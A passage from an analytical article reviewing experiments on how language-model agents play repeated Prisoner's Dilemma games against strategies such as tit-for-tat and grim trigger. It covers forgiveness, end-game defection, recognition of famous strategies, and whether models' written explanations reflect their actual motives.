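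The tit-for-tat result is much better evidence that the agent repairs cooperation than that it avoids provoking its partner. An early provocation lowers the score with that bot by only about a point if the agent then restores cooperation, so a score of 52.5 doesn't rule one out. Cross and colleagues attribute the score to consistent cooperation and some forgiveness, and report that the simpler agents fell into cycles of alternating defection. They also say the agent punished the corrigible bots until the bots changed, then cooperated with them. The same forgiveness may have lowered the agent's scores in scenarios 2 and 7, where the bot never returns to cooperation and Hypothetical Minds scored less than all three simpler agents.

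OPRE's higher scores with grim reciprocators are not evidence of restraint, because an agent that defected in every encounter would produce the same pattern. OPRE earned 34.5 points from the unconditional defector, 36.3 from the hair-trigger bot and 38.1 from the two-strikes bot, or 1.8 more for each defection that a bot tolerated. Cross and colleagues think OPRE did well mainly because it collects resources more efficiently. GPT-4 often crossed the map for resources when others were closer.

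Performance also varied by model. With the same surrounding software, GPT-4 did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than GPT-3.5, which did better than Meta's Llama 3 70B. These comparisons used three episodes per model. In a similar game, a 1,000-step episode with GPT-4 cost about $10, which helps explain the small samples.

### Text games in 2023 and 2024

Most experiments with language models have no map. The model reads the payoffs and the history of the match, then chooses one of two moves. It can't defect by accidentally walking over the wrong resource, and it can't miss a sanction that is written in its prompt, so these two common explanations for a reinforcement-learning agent's defection don't apply. But the model also can't collect just a few red resources or harm its partner between encounters, so these experiments can't detect an agent that stays just inside the rules.

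In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated, and GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes GPT-4 as a particularly unforgiving player. GPT-4 was the one retaliating here, so the result doesn't show how it responds when a partner retaliates against it. Still, a GPT-4 agent can be this unforgiving in one setting and forgive tit-for-tat in another. The simpler agents in Melting Pot used the same model as Hypothetical Minds but handled tit-for-tat far worse. An agent's behavior after a defection therefore depends on its prompts and surrounding software as well as on the model.

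Fontana and colleagues (2024) ran 100-round games with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 and found that all three tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the partner always cooperated. The partners defected at random, so the experiment tests how models respond to unprovoked defection, which may differ from how they respond to punishment.

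### Grim trigger and repair in 2025

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered five models in seven tournaments, most of which included classic strategies such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The payoffs match those in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, depending on the tournament, and the models knew the probability. No match lasted more than 30 rounds.

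Google's models provoked grim trigger in the tournaments with the longest matches. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 70% of its moves over 20 matches with this partner, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 68% over 34 matches. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so in every match where cooperation broke down. Not all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's defections, which made up 30% of its moves, were provocations, because defecting is also the best reply once grim trigger has started defecting.

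Many of the provocations probably came on the opening move. Across all partners in this tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected only 0.8% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. At that rate, provocations from the second round onwards would lead to defections on fewer than a tenth of its moves. The figure excludes the first round, when the model has no information about its partner. A model that opens with a defection and then keeps defecting isn't learning much from its partner's reply, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the Gemini models as willing to "experiment with defection".

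The match scores are less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21.9 points per match with grim trigger and 37.7 with win-stay, lose-shift. Steady cooperation and steady defection each earn at most about 3 points per round against win-stay, lose-shift, so those matches must have averaged about 12 rounds. The expected length was between 9 and 10, so some of the gap in scores came from matches that happened to run long.

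The study also gives each model's chance of cooperating after each outcome, which makes it possible to estimate how likely a model is to repair cooperation after exploiting a tit-for-tat player. To do so without delay, the model must cooperate in the next round, while its partner retaliates, and then cooperate again despite having just been exploited. If the model's choices depend only on the previous round, its chance of doing both is its chance of cooperating after exploiting a partner multiplied by its chance of cooperating after being exploited. The table uses the final tournament, which included a model from each of three companies.

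| Model | Cooperates after exploiting | Cooperates after being exploited | Immediate repair with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 65% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 32% | 47% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 16% | 9% | 1% |

The differences are large, but the last column is a projection because this tournament had no tit-for-tat player. The partners were the three models, a Bayesian player and a random player. The probabilities also depend on which partners a model faces. In the 10% tournament with classic strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated only 16% of the time after being exploited, which would lower its chance of immediate repair to about 5%.

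### Newer models in 2026

The largest set of results comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026). Felipe Affonso tested 25 models in games that mostly lasted ten rounds, and told the models how many rounds each game had. The table shows the percentage of moves on which some of the models cooperated. The figures combine all partners and up to ten games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

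| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

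A defection in round 1 is always unprovoked, and it would provoke a partner that retaliates after a single defection. On these figures, Claude Opus 4.6 would never have defected in round 1 against such a partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done so more than a third of the time, and GPT-5 Nano nearly always.

The best evidence on whether models avoid provoking a partner in later rounds comes from games with a partner that never retaliates. Affonso reports that Anthropic's larger models cooperated 100% of the time with an unconditional cooperator in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that always cooperated would not have provoked grim trigger. The sample is small because the larger models played each partner only once per game.

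Almost all these models stopped cooperating after a defection. GPT-5.4 cooperated 65% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection. It is missing from the table because the paper prints figures by round only for selected models. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, cooperating more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). Defecting is the best reply to a partner that keeps defecting, so the low figures aren't evidence of escalation. They also combine responses to sanctions with responses to unprovoked defections, including those of a partner that always defects.

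Affonso divides the reciprocating models into "strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, and less forgiving "grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro. The counts do not support much of a distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is classed as a strict reciprocator. Affonso argues that the strict reciprocators' occasional forgiveness prevents permanent mutual defection, but at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% per round, a model has only a one-in-three chance of forgiving even once in nine rounds. In a ten-round game, one defection would usually end cooperation with either kind of model, unless the partner forgave first.

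Results for an older model can be a poor guide to how its successors behave. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, cooperated 63% of the time after being exploited and 40% after mutual defection, compared with 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from two studies with different partners and games, so the models don't account for all of the difference. But Affonso found a similarly large change within a single study of OpenAI's small models, from 50% overall cooperation for GPT-4o mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini.

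More repetitions would make such comparisons more reliable. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has a useful design. It runs every condition 30 times and pairs DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator, as a matched comparison requires.

### When the partner can no longer punish

A model that cooperates only to avoid retaliation should defect once retaliation is impossible, and several Gemini models did. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner had no move left. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in the tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, but only 2% of the time in the equivalent tournament with a 75% chance. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters a self-interested player only if the match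 is at least 50% likely to continue, so the drop is in the direction the theory predicts.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such drop in the last round. Its cooperation had already fallen by then, probably because some partners had defected, since it cooperated to the end with the unconditional cooperator. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for models like this one, but acknowledges that they may just not apply end-of-game reasoning to cooperation.

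Changing partners also removes the threat of personal retaliation. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told open-weight models that their opponent would change between rounds, and gave those opponents no memory. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in comparable experiments. Fear of retaliation from the next partner poorly explains the models' cooperation, but a habit of cooperating or concern for the partner would explain it equally well.

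Cooperation in these tournaments isn't necessarily a sign of kindness. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini never defected first and cooperated in 96% of its moves. But in one explanation for cooperating, it mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending, then argued that cooperation could build trust for later rounds. That reasoning is self-interested, and it relies on later rounds that were unlikely to happen. Someone who saw only the moves couldn't distinguish it from generosity.

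### Recognising a famous game

A model may respond well to tit-for-tat because its training data included descriptions of the strategy. In one match, before observing any of its partner's moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash justified its opening move by naming tit-for-tat and calling it nice, retaliatory and forgiving, the terms Axelrod made standard. The prompt for Hypothetical Minds made recognition even easier because it named the Prisoner's Dilemma and labelled the green and red resources "cooperate" and "defect".

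Researchers have tried to disguise the game. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters, following Akata and colleagues, but the standard version kept the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses colours as labels and less familiar payoffs. Players earn 7 each for mutual cooperation, 10 for exploiting a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Such a disguise makes recognition less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the structure of the game is still visible.

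Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were reasoning and not just recalling the literature. Endings and partners were random, so no memorised recipe would always work, and the models played in distinct ways even though they had presumably been trained on much the same literature. This is a good argument against the idea that every model copies tit-for-tat. It is less convincing against recall in general, because the models could have learned from that literature that cooperation works better in long matches and defection in very short ones.

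Recognizing a partner's rule can help a language model. It may hold back because it has read what grim trigger does, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to meet retaliating partners in training to learn restraint. But as with the contest's hard-coded entries, success with a familiar rule is weak evidence that the model could work out a new one. The Coins bots would test this better, because few texts are likely to describe a partner that turns spiteful at the third mismatched coin in 150 steps.

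### Stated reasons as evidence of motive

An agent's written reasoning can distinguish motives that lead to the same moves. After six rounds of cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that its partner was probably either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocator like tit-for-tat. It decided to keep cooperating because a reciprocator would retaliate against defection, and it would then lose more than it had gained. An action log would show the seventh cooperative move but not that it was meant to avoid retaliation. The partner was actually playing win-stay, lose-shift, which no one could have known from six cooperative moves.

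It is harder to establish whether the models' stated reasons are their real ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and argue that the models reach their decisions by writing these explanations. The models wrote each explanation before the move, so it could have influenced the move. One mistake suggests that it may have. In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. It then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament, and which fits the faulty calculation better than the true odds.

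The researchers also point to a correlation between explanations and moves. After a partner's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their explanation discussed the partner's likely behaviour, and never when it didn't. But only about 23 of the sampled explanations left this out, and the history of the match could affect both the explanation and the move, since a partner that has defected many times gives a model more to write about and more reason to defect. The researchers also found that models discussed their partner slightly less after a defection. They take this as a sign of real reasoning because they see no reason for an after-the-fact justification to change. But it might well change, since retaliation is easy to justify in a sentence.

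The researchers had two language models label the explanations, and the models applied different standards for what counts as reasoning about an opponent. One required a definite hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any mention of the opponent's past moves.

A more direct test would edit the model's explanation before it chooses its move, replacing "my partner will retaliate" with "my partner never retaliates" and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model still cooperated as often as before, the expectation of retaliation was probably not why it cooperated. Evaluators can also check a stated motive against behaviour by changing the threat itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash does reasonably well on that check, because it wrote about retaliation in longer matches and stopped cooperating when matches became too short for retaliation to matter.
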